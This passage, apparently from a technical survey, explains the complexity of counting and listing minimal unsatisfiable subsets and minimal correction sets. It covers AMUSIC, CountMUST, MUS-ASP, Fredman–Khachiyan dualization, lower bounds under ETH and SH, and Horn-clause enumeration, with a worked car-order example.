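Counting problems have their own complexity classes. #P contains those in which a single candidate can be checked quickly, such as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. In #·coNP, checking a single candidate is a coNP problem. Thimm and Wallner (2019), in *On the Complexity of Inconsistency Measurement*, prove that counting MUSes and counting MSSes are both #·coNP-complete. The MSS result also covers MCSes, since each MCS is the complement of an MSS. Under standard assumptions, even deciding whether there are at least k MUSes lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, which starts with NP and Σ2.

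The proof for MUSes starts from a formula φ with two groups of variables, x and y. Counting the assignments to x under which φ holds for all values of y is known to be #·coNP-complete. For each x variable, the constructed knowledge base has one constraint that makes it true and one that makes it false. A further constraint, ψ, requires φ to be false. Auxiliary variables prevent any conflict until a set includes at least one constraint for every x variable. A MUS that contains ψ therefore has exactly one constraint per x variable, and these constraints define an assignment to x. Together with ψ, they are inconsistent exactly when φ holds under that assignment for all values of y. The required count is therefore the number of MUSes in the knowledge base minus the number after ψ is removed.

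Although counting MUSes and counting MSSes are complete for the same class, Bendík and Meel expect MUSes to be harder to count in practice, because the best known methods need fewer solver calls to find a single MSS than to find a single MUS. They knew of no efficient way to convert one count into the other.

In databases, by contrast, MUSes can be easier to count than maximal consistent subsets. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (2019) considers rules that limit the number of rows in a minimal conflict, which allows the MUSes to be counted in polynomial time. If every conflict is a pair, for example, a table of 1,000 rows has 499,500 pairs to check. Counting the maximal consistent subsets is still #P-complete in general. Some cases are easy, such as the table of addresses, where the count is the product of the numbers of different addresses recorded for each person.

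### Estimating the count from a random sample

Bendík and Meel's program AMUSIC estimates the number of MUSes without listing them all. It adapts a method for counting satisfying assignments, and it proceeds as follows:

1. List MUSes up to a fixed limit. If there are fewer than the limit, the count is exact and the program stops.
2. Compute the intersection of the MUSes and, as far as a time limit allows, discard constraints that are in no MUS. This leaves the count unchanged and narrows the search.
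3. Draw m random parity tests. For each test, toss a coin for every constraint to select about half of them, and one more coin to choose "even" or "odd". A subset passes if it contains an even (or odd) number of the selected constraints. The tests divide all the subsets into 2^m cells, and the program keeps the cell of subsets that pass every test.
4. Choose m so that the cell has fewer MUSes than the limit but would reach the limit with one test fewer.
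5. Find the MUSes in the cell one by one, and multiply their number by 2^m.
6. Repeat from step 3 with new coin tosses, and return the median of the estimates.

For the six clauses, a parity test might select C2, C3 and C4. The MUS {C1, C2} contains one of these clauses, {C1, C3, C4} contains two and {C1, C5, C6} contains none. The "even" cell has two MUSes and gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4, while the "odd" cell has one and gives 1 × 2 = 2. The true number is three, which is also the average of the two estimates. The relative error shrinks as the numbers grow. For 20 extras and wiring for nine, 12 tests create 4,096 cells, which average 45 MUSes each. A cell with 47 would give an estimate of 192,512, about 4 per cent above the true 184,756.

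The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If the true number of MUSes is N, the estimate lies between N/(1+ε) and N(1+ε) with probability at least 1−δ. Bendík and Meel used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 in their tests, which means each estimate has at least an 80 per cent probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of N.

For n constraints, AMUSIC explicitly finds only on the order of log n · log(1/δ) / ε² MUSes. Each factor has its own source:

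- Whether one MUS falls into the cell is independent of whether any other given one does. If the expected number in the cell is t, the actual number typically differs from it by √t or less, a fraction 1/√t of the total. To keep this fraction below ε, t has to be about 1/ε².
- Every additional test can only remove MUSes from the cell. The program can therefore find the right m by a form of binary search, which examines about log n cells.
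- The median is far off only if at least half of the rounds are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of rounds. About log(1/δ) rounds are enough.

Finding even a few MUSes can take a lot of computation when they have to be in a particular cell. The shrink procedure doesn't help, because deleting a constraint can change the parities and take the set out of the cell. AMUSIC uses a solver to find a subset in the cell such that every assignment violates at least one member and, for every member, some assignment satisfies all the others. This problem alternates "there is", "for every" and "there is", which places it in Σ3, one level above Σ2.

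Bendík and Meel tested AMUSIC on 1,353 generated formulas about limits on how many processes may run at once. The simplest have the structure of the wiring example. The MUS count of each formula can be calculated from an equation, so the estimates could be checked. The formulas had 78 to 361 clauses and between 120 and 1.7 billion MUSes. The full guarantee required 66 rounds, and the time limit was 7,200 seconds. AMUSIC completed all 66 rounds on 251 formulas, some on 945, and none on 157. Its estimates were within a factor of 1.1 whenever it completed all the rounds, and missed the factor of 1.8 once when it completed only some.

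Of two programs that list MUSes, MARCO finished only on formulas with at most about a million MUSes, and MCS-MUS only on formulas with at most about 100,000. AMUSIC estimated the number of MUSes for formulas with around a billion. Its accuracy is impressive, but the formulas were small and very regular, and on most of them AMUSIC ran out of time before it could give the promised guarantee.

### Exact counts

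*Counting Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, published a year later by the same researchers, Bendík and Meel, shows how to find the exact number of MUSes by subtraction. Their program, CountMUST, counts the subsets in a collection called a wrapper, which contains every MUS and otherwise only consistent sets. It then subtracts the number of consistent sets in the wrapper.

The simplest wrapper consists of every set whose remaining members are consistent whichever one is removed. These are exactly the consistent sets and the MUSes. For the six clauses, the wrapper has 44 members, of which 41 are consistent, leaving 44 − 41 = 3 MUSes.

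This indirect method avoids the computationally hard part of the definition of a MUS. Stating directly that a set is inconsistent requires a claim about every assignment. The wrapper requires only that removing any one constraint from the set leaves a satisfiable set, which an ordinary formula can express with a separate copy of the variables for each constraint. The remaining task is projected model counting, which counts the different combinations of values that selected variables take in a formula's satisfying assignments. Here the selected variables record which constraints are in the set, so each set is counted once no matter how many satisfying assignments correspond to it. Efficient programs for this task already existed.

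The simplest wrapper is usually far too large, since a knowledge base can have exponentially many consistent subsets. CountMUST therefore adds conditions that every MUS meets, such as containing the intersection of all the MUSes and sharing a constraint with each known MCS. Also, if a clause in a MUS contains a literal, another clause in the MUS must contain the opposite literal. In the six-clause example, the intersection condition reduces the wrapper from 44 sets to the 12 that contain C1, nine of them consistent. The condition on literals then eliminates all nine. The set {C1, C3} fails, for example, because C3 contains x2 and neither clause contains "not x2". This leaves exactly the three MUSes in the wrapper, with no consistent sets to subtract. The best versions of CountMUST produced a wrapper containing only MUSes on 87 per cent of the instances they completed.

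*An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) returns to listing, but with an answer set programming (ASP) solver, which takes a set of rules and searches for minimal sets of facts that satisfy them. The rules of its program, MUS-ASP, select a subset of the clauses and reject it unless every assignment violates at least one clause in it. To cover every assignment, the rules mark all variables as both true and false once a selected clause fails. This marking is an answer only if no smaller marking satisfies the rules, and an assignment that satisfied all the selected clauses would be a smaller one. The solver then returns the selections that contain no smaller valid selection, which are the MUSes, and MUS-ASP counts them as they arrive.

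Both papers compared programs with a limit of 3,600 seconds per instance. The 2021 test had 2,553 instances with up to 1,000 clauses. UNIMUS, like MARCO, is a listing program.

| Program | How it counts | Solved, 2021 test | Solved, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountMUST | exact, by subtraction | 1,500 | 887 |
| MUS-ASP | exact, by listing | – | 925 |
| UNIMUS | exact, by listing | 833 | 545 |
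| MARCO | exact, by listing | 799 | – |
| AMUSIC | estimate | 623 | – |

The two columns are not comparable, as the results for CountMUST and UNIMUS show. Within the 2025 test, MUS-ASP solved every instance that CountMUST solved and 38 more. Much of its success comes from conditions taken from CountMUST. In a separate comparison, it solved 303 instances without these conditions and 927 with all five. It also becomes slower as formulas grow. In Kabir and Meel's tests of listing, MUS-ASP found no MUS on 85 to 92 instances where the established program in the comparison found at least one.

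AMUSIC's estimates are still useful, even though CountMUST, the exact counter, solved more instances overall. For 319 instances in the 2021 test, only AMUSIC produced a count. It handled formulas with around 100 million MUSes, whereas CountMUST and the listing programs stopped at about a million. The number of clauses limits AMUSIC more, while the number of MUSes limits CountMUST more. A program that counts MUSes by listing them can never handle the worst cases, however good its solver is.

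### What a count offers someone who wants explanations

A count is most useful for deciding whether to attempt a complete list. A person can read all the MUSes if there are 40, but an estimate of a billion rules that out even if it is off by a factor of 1.8. However, a counter's running time is hard to predict, so on an easy instance it may be quicker just to start listing.

The number of MUSes is a crude measure of how severe an inconsistency is. The car order has three MUSes, and dropping the tow bar resolves them all. Three separate contradictory pairs also have three MUSes, but resolving them takes three removals. Restating rules in different words can also multiply the MUSes without adding any disagreement.

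*Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) describes a refinement that weights each MUS by one divided by its size, on the idea that a contradiction among fewer constraints is more obvious. Thimm and Wallner illustrate this with a lottery that has exactly one winning ticket. If each of 1,000 ticket holders expects to lose, each belief is reasonable even though the beliefs are jointly inconsistent. With only two tickets, the individual beliefs would not be reasonable. On this measure, the car order scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/6 and the three pairs score 3/2. The pairs now rank as worse, but the score still does not show which constraints to change.

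The intersection and union of all MUSes are more useful than the number of MUSes for deciding which constraints to remove. If a constraint is in every MUS, as C1 is, removing it alone restores consistency, and it can be found without listing the MUSes. If the intersection is empty, no single removal will be enough. A constraint outside the union, such as C7, can stay whatever the user decides about the rest.

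CountMUST can count a formula's MUSes without producing any of them, so the count alone doesn't supply an explanation. AMUSIC does find a few MUSes, in randomly chosen cells, and Bendík and Meel suggest, as future work, developing the method into a sampler that draws MUSes almost uniformly at random.

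## Can a complete list be produced in time polynomial in its length?

A knowledge base of m contradictory pairs has 2^m MCSes, so no algorithm can list them all in time polynomial in the number of constraints. Researchers therefore measure a listing algorithm's running time against the combined size of its input and output. This is a fairer standard because it allows far more time for listing 10^15 MCSes than for listing a thousand.

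No algorithm can list the MCSes of every knowledge base in time polynomial in the input and output unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A consistent knowledge base has exactly one MCS, the empty set, so such an algorithm would finish quickly on it. One could then test any knowledge base for consistency by running the algorithm for that long and checking whether it has listed the empty set, but testing the consistency of clauses is NP-complete. Defrain, Jazeron and Makino (2026), in *A note on the intractability of enumerating the maximal satisfiable subformulas*, start from this observation and ask what happens when consistency checks are fast, so that any remaining difficulty must come from the listing itself.

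### Three standards of speed

Three standards are in common use:

- **Output-polynomial time**: the total time for the complete list is polynomial in the size of the input and output together.
- **Incremental-polynomial time**: for every i, the first i answers arrive in time polynomial in the input size and i.
- **Polynomial delay**: the wait before the first answer, between any two consecutive answers and after the last one is polynomial in the input size alone.

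Any algorithm with polynomial delay runs in incremental-polynomial time, and any incremental-polynomial algorithm runs in output-polynomial time. These guarantees allow very different waits for explanations. An output-polynomial algorithm may print nothing until the end. An incremental-polynomial algorithm produces the first answers early, but the waits can grow. If the wait after i answers is i² microseconds, it is one second after 1,000 answers and more than 11 days after a million. With polynomial delay, the same bound applies to the wait for every answer.

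After printing the last explanation, the algorithm keeps running to establish that none is missing. Someone who stops it early may have every explanation without knowing it.

### Every hypergraph is a knowledge base

A hypergraph is a finite set of vertices together with a collection of subsets of it, called edges. Dualizing a hypergraph means computing all the minimal hitting sets of its edges. By the duality theorem, a program that has all the MUSes of a knowledge base can dualize them to obtain the MCSes. Conversely, dualizing any hypergraph whose edges are non-empty and do not contain one another amounts to computing MCSes from MUSes, because, as shown earlier, those edges are the MUSes of some knowledge base.

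That knowledge base has a soft constraint "xv is true" for each vertex v and, for each edge, a hard clause requiring at least one of the edge's variables to be false. A set of soft constraints is consistent with the hard clauses unless it includes the constraints for every vertex of some edge, so a consistency check only has to scan the list of edges.

Suppose a car has four optional extras, a, b, c and d. One rule forbids having a and b together, and another forbids having b, c and d together. If a customer wants all four, the minimal conflicts (MUSes) are {a, b} and {b, c, d}. These are the edges of the hypergraph. The minimal corrections (MCSes) are its minimal hitting sets, {b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. In general, the MCSes are the minimal hitting sets of the edges, so an output-polynomial algorithm for listing MCSes would also solve dualization in output-polynomial time. The same is true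 of an output-polynomial algorithm that lists MUSes and MCSes together, because the MUSes only add a copy of the input to the output.

Listing the MUSes alone is no easier. If we replace the hard clauses with the single hard formula "there is an edge whose variables are all false", a set of soft constraints is consistent exactly when it involves none of the variables of some edge. The MCSes are then the edges, and the MUSes are the minimal hitting sets.

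If consistency can be checked in polynomial time, dualization is also the only serious obstacle to listing MUSes and MCSes together. Suppose a program has found some of each. If the known MCSes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the known MUSes, every set of constraints either contains a known MUS or lies inside a known MSS, so both lists are complete. Otherwise, some set does neither, and the program finds one and checks its consistency. If the set is inconsistent, shrinking it gives a new MUS. If it is consistent, growing it gives a new MSS and hence a new MCS. Several practical enumerators discussed later use this idea.

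Listing the MCSes alone can be harder than listing both kinds, relative to the length of the output. In the two-route chain, the MUSes vastly outnumber the MCSes, so a joint algorithm could spend nearly all its time on MUSes. Defrain and colleagues prove that no algorithm can list the MSSes, or the MCSes, of Horn clauses in output-polynomial time unless P = NP. Horn clauses have at most one literal without "not", and a solver can check their consistency in polynomial time. The proof translates a formula with m clauses of three literals each into 6m + 1 Horn clauses and a short list of MSSes. A further MSS exists exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, so an output-polynomial listing algorithm could decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

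A set of Horn clauses does not list its conflicts explicitly, and there may be exponentially many. Dualization is easier because its input lists them all, but strong evidence emerged only in 2026 that even dualization cannot produce a complete list in time polynomial in its length.

### The algorithms of Fredman and Khachiyan

Dualization has an output-polynomial algorithm exactly when one can decide in polynomial time whether a given list of a hypergraph's minimal hitting sets is complete. Given such an algorithm, one can test a list by running the algorithm for the longest time it could need if the list were complete, then checking whether it has finished and produced exactly the listed sets. Conversely, a polynomial-time test for completeness makes it possible to find missing sets one at a time. One can therefore convert any output-polynomial algorithm for listing minimal hitting sets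 into an incremental-polynomial one, as Schirneck (2026) notes in *Transversal Rank, Conformality and Enumeration*.

The fastest known test comes from Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan. Their 1996 paper contains two algorithms, A and B, which both take a collection of conflicts and a collection of corrections and decide whether each collection consists of exactly the minimal hitting sets of the other. Eiter, Makino and Gottlob (2006) describe the paper in detail in *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization*.

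Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether to keep or drop each constraint. If the collections of conflicts and corrections match, every outcome either keeps all of some conflict or drops all of some correction. The probability of keeping all s members of a conflict, or of dropping all s members of a correction, is 1/2^s, so these probabilities must add up to at least 1 over both collections. In the car order from the first section, the three conflicts contribute 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 and the five corrections contribute 1/2 + 4 × 1/8, for a total of 1.5.

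If the two collections together contain m sets, at least one set has no more than log₂ m members, since otherwise the total would be below 1. Every set in the other collection shares a member with this short set, so some member of the short set occurs in at least 1/log₂ m of the sets in the other collection. With a million sets in total, some constraint is in at least a twentieth of the conflicts or a twentieth of the corrections.

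Algorithm A picks such a constraint x and splits the problem in two:

1. If x is dropped, the conflicts that contain x disappear, and x can be deleted from every correction.
2. If x is kept, the corrections that contain x disappear, and x can be deleted from every conflict.

The algorithm removes any set that now contains another of its kind and tests both parts in the same way. Suppose someone leaves the correction {C1} off the list for the car order. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the coin-toss condition does not reveal the mistake, but splitting on C1 does. Dropping C1 leaves no conflicts, so the only minimal correction should be the empty set. None of the four remaining corrections is empty, because the empty set would have come from deleting C1 from {C1}.

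Because x is so common, one part is smaller by a noticeable factor, and the other is at least slightly smaller. The running time is therefore at most N^O(log² N), where N is the combined size of the two collections. Algorithm B improves the split when x is common in one collection but rare in the other. It solves one part, then uses the result to break the other into many much smaller tests, one for each set containing x in one of the collections. This lowers the bound to N^O(log N / log log N).

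Such running times are called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows very slowly instead of staying constant. For Algorithm B, the exponent is about 4χ, where χ^χ = N. The value of χ is 7 when N is about 820,000, and 12 when N is about 9 trillion.

### Turning satisfiability into a missing hitting set

In October 2026, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa's *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* gave the first strong evidence that no polynomial-time test exists for whether a list of minimal hitting sets is complete. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the original proof, which the three researchers reconstructed and rewrote. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause is satisfiable. It converts the formula into a hypergraph and a list of some of the hypergraph's minimal hitting sets. The list is incomplete exactly when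 the formula is satisfiable.

The first version of the hypergraph divides the variables into k blocks of at most b variables and has one vertex for each way of assigning values to the variables in a block. Each block has an edge containing all its vertices, and each clause has an edge containing the vertices whose values make the clause true. For example, if the blocks are {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, each block has four vertices. The edge for the clause "x1 or x3 or not x4" contains the two vertices in the first block that make x1 true and the three in the second block that make x3 true or x4 false.

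A set with exactly one vertex from each block describes a complete truth assignment, and it hits every edge if and only if that assignment satisfies the formula. But some minimal hitting sets contain two vertices from the same block. These describe no assignment, because they give the same variables two different sets of values. A complete list must still include them, and there may be far too many to write down.

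The remedy is to enlarge the edges so that all these unwanted hitting sets become small:

1. Choose a prime number q and calculate modulo q. Label each vertex with a polynomial of degree less than t, using different polynomials for different vertices in the same block.
2. Assign each original edge its own number, at which all the polynomials will be evaluated.
3. Replace each original edge with q^k larger copies, one for every sequence a1, …, ak of values modulo q. To make a copy, add every vertex in block i whose polynomial does not have the value ai at the edge's number.

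Suppose a set has only one vertex in each block. Each original edge has a copy whose sequence consists of the values of these vertices. None of these vertices was added to that copy, so the set hits the copy only if it hits the original edge. Satisfying assignments therefore still correspond to minimal hitting sets with k vertices, and other assignments still miss an edge.

Suppose a hitting set contains two vertices from block i. If their polynomials have different values at an edge's number, those values can't both equal ai, so each of the edge's q^k copies contains at least one of the two vertices. Different polynomials of degree less than t agree at no more than t − 1 numbers. Modulo 5, for example, 1 + x and 3 are equal only at x = 2. The pair therefore hits every copy of all but at most t − 1 original edges. For each remaining edge, two more vertices from the hitting set are enough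 to hit all the copies. If the hitting set is minimal, it has at most 2 + 2(t − 1) = 2t vertices.

Kobayashi and colleagues choose k greater than 2t. They try all sets of at most 2t vertices and list every minimal hitting set among them. Any minimal hitting set missing from the list must have one vertex from each block, so it describes a satisfying assignment.

In the construction, using many small blocks creates more copies of every edge, about q^k, while using few large blocks creates more vertices and so more small sets to try. These effects balance when t is about (n/log n)^(1/3), which gives a combined size N of 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)). This is enormous, but far below the formula's 2^n assignments. For 1,000 variables, the exponent is about 215, ignoring constant factors.

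A polynomial-time completeness test would thus decide 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n^(2/3)) time. When Kobayashi and colleagues wrote their paper, most complexity theorists considered this impossible because it would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT requires time at least 2^(εn) for some fixed ε > 0. Under ETH, the construction rules out any test that takes time N^o(√(log N / log log N)), and therefore any output-polynomial algorithm for dualization.

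### The bound after the fall of ETH

ETH turned out to be false about two weeks later. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that runs faster than ETH allows, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a proof that a computer can check. The claim that dualization is hard under ETH is therefore vacuous as stated.

The construction does not depend on ETH, however, and has enough slack to work with a weaker hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. They show that SH is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) time. For large enough n, that exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes ETH, but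 larger than n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, so the algorithms do not refute SH.

A polynomial-time completeness test would bring the exponent for 3-SAT below n^0.7, contradicting SH. So if SH is true, output-polynomial dualization is still impossible. A slightly more careful calculation also rules out a running time of N^((log N)^(1/2−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0, which is almost the original bound. Such an algorithm would lower the exponent for 3-SAT much more than the algorithm that refuted ETH did.

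How much confidence SH deserves is uncertain, since ETH also looked safe until that October. But nothing suggests that the new algorithms make listing easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

Works from before October 2026, including those of Eiter and colleagues and Schirneck, describe the existence of an output-polynomial algorithm for dualization as a major open problem. That description is out of date, although the negative answer depends on SH. Nobody has derived that answer from P ≠ NP alone, and Kobayashi and colleagues explain why the usual method, a polynomial-time translation from an NP-complete problem, will probably fail. Combined with Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm, such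 a translation would give quasi-polynomial algorithms for every problem in NP, which would contradict SH.

### Lower bounds that need no hypothesis

Elbassioni (2026) proves in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* that these algorithms do not run in polynomial time. The proof does not assume ETH, SH or even P ≠ NP. Implementations run much faster than the worst-case bounds suggest, which had raised hopes that a better analysis might show the algorithms to be polynomial.

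The hard inputs for Algorithm A come from a family of formulas in which each variable appears exactly once. The second formula in the family is "((x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4)) or ((x5 or x6) and (x7 or x8))". As a hypergraph problem, it has eight constraints, four conflicts with four members each, and eight corrections with two members each. The next formula joins four copies of this one in the same pattern and has 32 constraints, 64 conflicts and 128 corrections.

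On a matching pair of collections, Algorithm A has to follow both branches of every split, so its run forms a decision tree, which determines the value of the formula by asking about one variable at a time. Elbassioni finds a lower bound on the number of leaves, the end points of such a tree:

- The formula can be written as a polynomial that has the right value whenever all the variables are 0 or 1. For "x1 or x2", this is x1 + x2 − x1x2.
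- Any decision tree gives another way to write the same polynomial, with at most one term per leaf. Each term is a product of factors x and 1 − x, for the answers "true" and "false" on the way to that leaf.
- The complex number z = (1 + i√3)/2 is at distance 1 from both 0 and 1. If every variable is set to z, each factor has absolute value 1, and so does each term.
- The number of leaves is therefore at least the absolute value of the polynomial at this point.

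The absolute value is √3, about 1.7, for "x1 or x2" and about 7.9 for the eight-variable formula, so every decision tree for the eight-variable formula has at least eight leaves. The value grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is proportional to (log N)², so Algorithm A makes N^Ω(log N) recursive calls on this family, whichever constraint it picks for each split. Elbassioni presents his bounds as the first superpolynomial ones for the two algorithms, but Eiter and colleagues had already reported a bound of this size for Algorithm A in 2006 and credited it to Gurvich and Khachiyan.

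Algorithm B does not follow this pattern, because it uses the result of one part to simplify the other. Elbassioni therefore adapts the enlarged edges of Kobayashi and colleagues so that many of the smaller tests B creates are copies of the original problem with one fewer block and polynomials of degree one lower. The number of these copies multiplies from level to level, so B makes at least N^Ω(√(log N / log log N)) calls. Both bounds count repeated subproblems separately, so they do not apply to a program that stores and reuses earlier results.

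The same hypergraphs are bad for Berge multiplication, perhaps the most obvious way to dualize. It takes the edges one at a time and keeps a list of the minimal hitting sets of the edges so far. This list may become huge along the way even if it is short at the end. Eiter and colleagues give the example of n constraints in which any two conflict. There are only n minimal corrections, each of which removes all but one constraint. But if the algorithm starts with n/2 disjoint pairs, its list grows to 2^(n/2) sets, more than a million for n = 40.

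A better order of edges avoids the problem here, but Takata had found hypergraphs for which the intermediate list reaches size N^Ω(log log N) in every order, where N is the combined size of the input and final output. Elbassioni raises this lower bound to N^Ω(√(log N / log log N)). In his hypergraphs, leaving out any edge creates very many new minimal hitting sets, so the list is too long just before the last step, whichever edge comes last.

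The table shows what remains open. Each entry is the exponent of N in the worst-case running time, up to a constant factor.

| | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | log N | log² N |
| Algorithm B | √(log N / log log N) | log N / log log N |
| Best possible algorithm, if SH is true | (log N)^(1/2−ε) | log N / log log N |

If SH is true, the exponent for the best possible algorithm lies between roughly the square root of log N and roughly log N. A version of the construction that turned a formula with n variables into a hypergraph of size about 2^(√n), instead of about 2^(n^(2/3)), would raise the lower bound to nearly log N. Under SH, the hypergraphs could not be much smaller than that, because Algorithm B would then solve 3-SAT faster than SH allows.

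### When every conflict is small

The hypergraphs in these proofs have very large edges, but real conflicts are often short. Eiter and Gottlob showed in 1995 that if no conflict has more than a fixed number r of constraints, the MCSes can be listed in incremental-polynomial time. According to Schirneck, the best known bound on the wait for the next MCS after i have been listed is proportional to i^(r+2). For r = 3, this factor is already 10^15 after 1,000 MCSes.

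For r = 2, where every conflict is a pair, algorithms with polynomial delay have existed since the 1970s. Pairs are easier to handle than larger conflicts because, after adding a constraint v to a consistent set, there is only one way to restore consistency, which is to remove everything that contradicts v. If {u, v, w} is a conflict instead, one can remove either u or w, and with many such conflicts the choices multiply. The result for pairs also applies to listing MUSes from MCSes when no MCS has more than two members. This is true of the two-route chain, so once a program has the chain's 4m + 2 MCSes, it can list the 2^m MUSes with polynomial delay.

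In October 2026, Mary's *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* adapted the construction of Kobayashi and colleagues to small conflicts by keeping t fixed instead of letting it grow with n. The hypergraph then has about 2^(n/t) edges, but only polynomially many minimal hitting sets with at most 2t members. Mary then swaps the two collections, so that the small hitting sets become the conflicts and the edges supply a list of known corrections. By duality, another correction exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

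An algorithm with polynomial delay would only need to print one correction more than the list contains to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. For t = 2, where no conflict has more than four members, this would take about 2^(n/2) time for any fixed limit on clause length. That would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which the time needed approaches 2^n as the limit increases. Mary concluded that, under SETH, polynomial delay is impossible for every r of 4 or more. The case r = 3 stayed open, because the construction would need t = 1, and just writing down the hypergraph would then take about 2^n time.

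SETH was refuted along with ETH, since the new algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length. Mary's theorem is still correct as a conditional statement, but it no longer gives a reason to think that polynomial delay is impossible, so the question is open again for every fixed r of 3 or more. His argument may well be repairable, because Brunner and colleagues mention a related hypothesis, about formulas with no limit on clause length, that the new algorithms do not affect, and Mary's construction uses clause length only to limit the number of clauses. SH also still rules out a single algorithm whose running time has the same polynomial bound for every r, because such an algorithm would solve dualization in output-polynomial time.

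| Largest conflict | Incremental-polynomial time | Polynomial delay |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | yes | yes |
| r = 3 | yes | open |
| fixed r ≥ 4 | yes | open (impossible under SETH, which is false) |
| no limit | no, if SH is true | no, if SH is true |

### Large conflicts with a simple structure

Large conflicts can also be easy to handle if they overlap in a sufficiently regular way. One measure of this regularity is the VC-dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The conflicts shatter a set of constraints if, for each of its subsets, some conflict contains that subset and no other constraints from the set. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set they shatter.

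Suppose the constraints are hourly bookings of a room that can't be used for too many hours in a row, so every conflict is a run of consecutive bookings. No run contains the first and third of three bookings without the second, so the conflicts can't shatter any set of three, and the VC-dimension is at most 2 however long the runs are. The VC-dimension is also low when conflicts are small. If each conflict has at most r constraints, the VC-dimension is at most r, because shattering a set requires a conflict that contains all of it.

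Mary (2026), in *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension*, proves that the MCSes can be listed in incremental-polynomial time whenever the VC-dimension of the conflicts is below some fixed number k. The algorithm tests whether the MCSes found so far are complete by dualizing them back. If they are complete, their minimal hitting sets are exactly the conflicts. If not, there is some other minimal hitting set T, and the algorithm looks for it in two places:

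1. T may overlap with some set of k constraints in a way that no conflict does. There are at most 2^k such overlaps for each set of k constraints, and the algorithm can check each of them in polynomial time.
2. Otherwise, T overlaps with every set of k constraints in the same way as some conflict does. A classical result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, implies that when the VC-dimension is below k, only about n^k sets have this property, where n is the number of constraints. The algorithm builds them all and tests each one.

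It obtains a missing MCS from any such T by choosing a minimal hitting set of the conflicts that avoids T. This covers many earlier special cases, including conflicts of limited size, conflicts that share only a few constraints, and knowledge bases in which each constraint is in only a few conflicts.

However, the bound on the running time is high. When g MCSes are known, one test takes on the order of 2^k (ng)^(k+1) + n^(2k+1) g steps. For the room bookings, where k is 3, that is nearly 10^21 steps with n = 100 bookings and g = 1,000 known MCSes. The theorem shows that listing remains tractable in principle for such conflicts, but Mary acknowledges that more efficient algorithms already existed for most of the special cases.

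## For which kinds of knowledge base is listing easier?

Checking consistency takes polynomial time if a knowledge base contains only Horn clauses, only clauses with at most two literals, only linear inequalities, or only database tables with functional dependencies. The number of explanations can still be exponential. For example, the two-route chain has 2^m MUSes, although all its clauses are Horn and have at most two literals. Fast checks also do not guarantee fast listing. A program can list every MUS in such a database by comparing pairs of rows, but no output-polynomial algorithm exists for linear inequalities unless P = NP.

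### Horn clauses

A Horn clause has at most one literal without "not", so it works as a rule for drawing conclusions. All six clauses of the car order are Horn. C1 is the fact x1. C3 derives x2 from x1, and C5 derives x3 from x1. C2, C4 and C6 derive a contradiction from x1, x2 and x3 respectively. To check consistency, a solver starts from the facts and applies the rules until it reaches a contradiction or nothing new follows.

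In *On the Complexity of Axiom Pinpointing in the EL Family*, Peñaloza and Sertkaya give an algorithm that lists the MUSes of a set of Horn clauses with polynomial delay. It relies on the fact that no MUS contains two rules with the same conclusion, since whichever rule applies first makes the other unnecessary.

To find further MUSes, a search has to exclude some clauses and force others to take part. Excluding a clause just means deleting it. Forcing one is normally the hard part, and Peñaloza and Sertkaya prove that deciding whether a given clause is in any MUS is NP-complete even for Horn clauses. Their algorithm avoids this problem by forcing a clause only when something else already needs its conclusion. It then deletes every other clause with that conclusion. The steps are:

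1. Find one MUS and write its clauses in an order in which they can be applied, t1 to tm, so that tm derives the contradiction.
2. For each i from 1 to m, make a smaller knowledge base by deleting ti and, for each clause after ti in the order, every other clause with the same conclusion.
3. Check each smaller knowledge base. Discard it if it is consistent, and otherwise repeat from step 1 on it.

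Every MUS in the i-th smaller knowledge base contains all the clauses after ti. If i is less than m, this is because tm is the only remaining way to reach a contradiction, and each earlier clause back to t(i+1) is the only remaining way to derive something that a later clause needs. Any MUS other than the one just found lacks at least one of t1 to tm. If ti is the last of these that it lacks, the MUS appears in the i-th smaller knowledge base and in no other, so the algorithm finds every MUS exactly once.

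For the car order, suppose the first MUS is {C1, C5, C6}, in that order. Deleting C6 leaves C1 to C5, which are still inconsistent. Deleting C5 and forcing C6 means deleting C2 and C4 as well, which leaves the consistent set {C1, C3, C6}. Deleting C1 and forcing the other two leaves {C3, C5, C6}, which is also consistent. Only the first branch continues, and it gives {C1, C3, C4} and then {C1, C2}. The run creates eight smaller knowledge bases, of which six are consistent. Each consistent one takes a single check, and each inconsistent one immediately yields a new MUS, so the search never spends long on a branch with no MUS.

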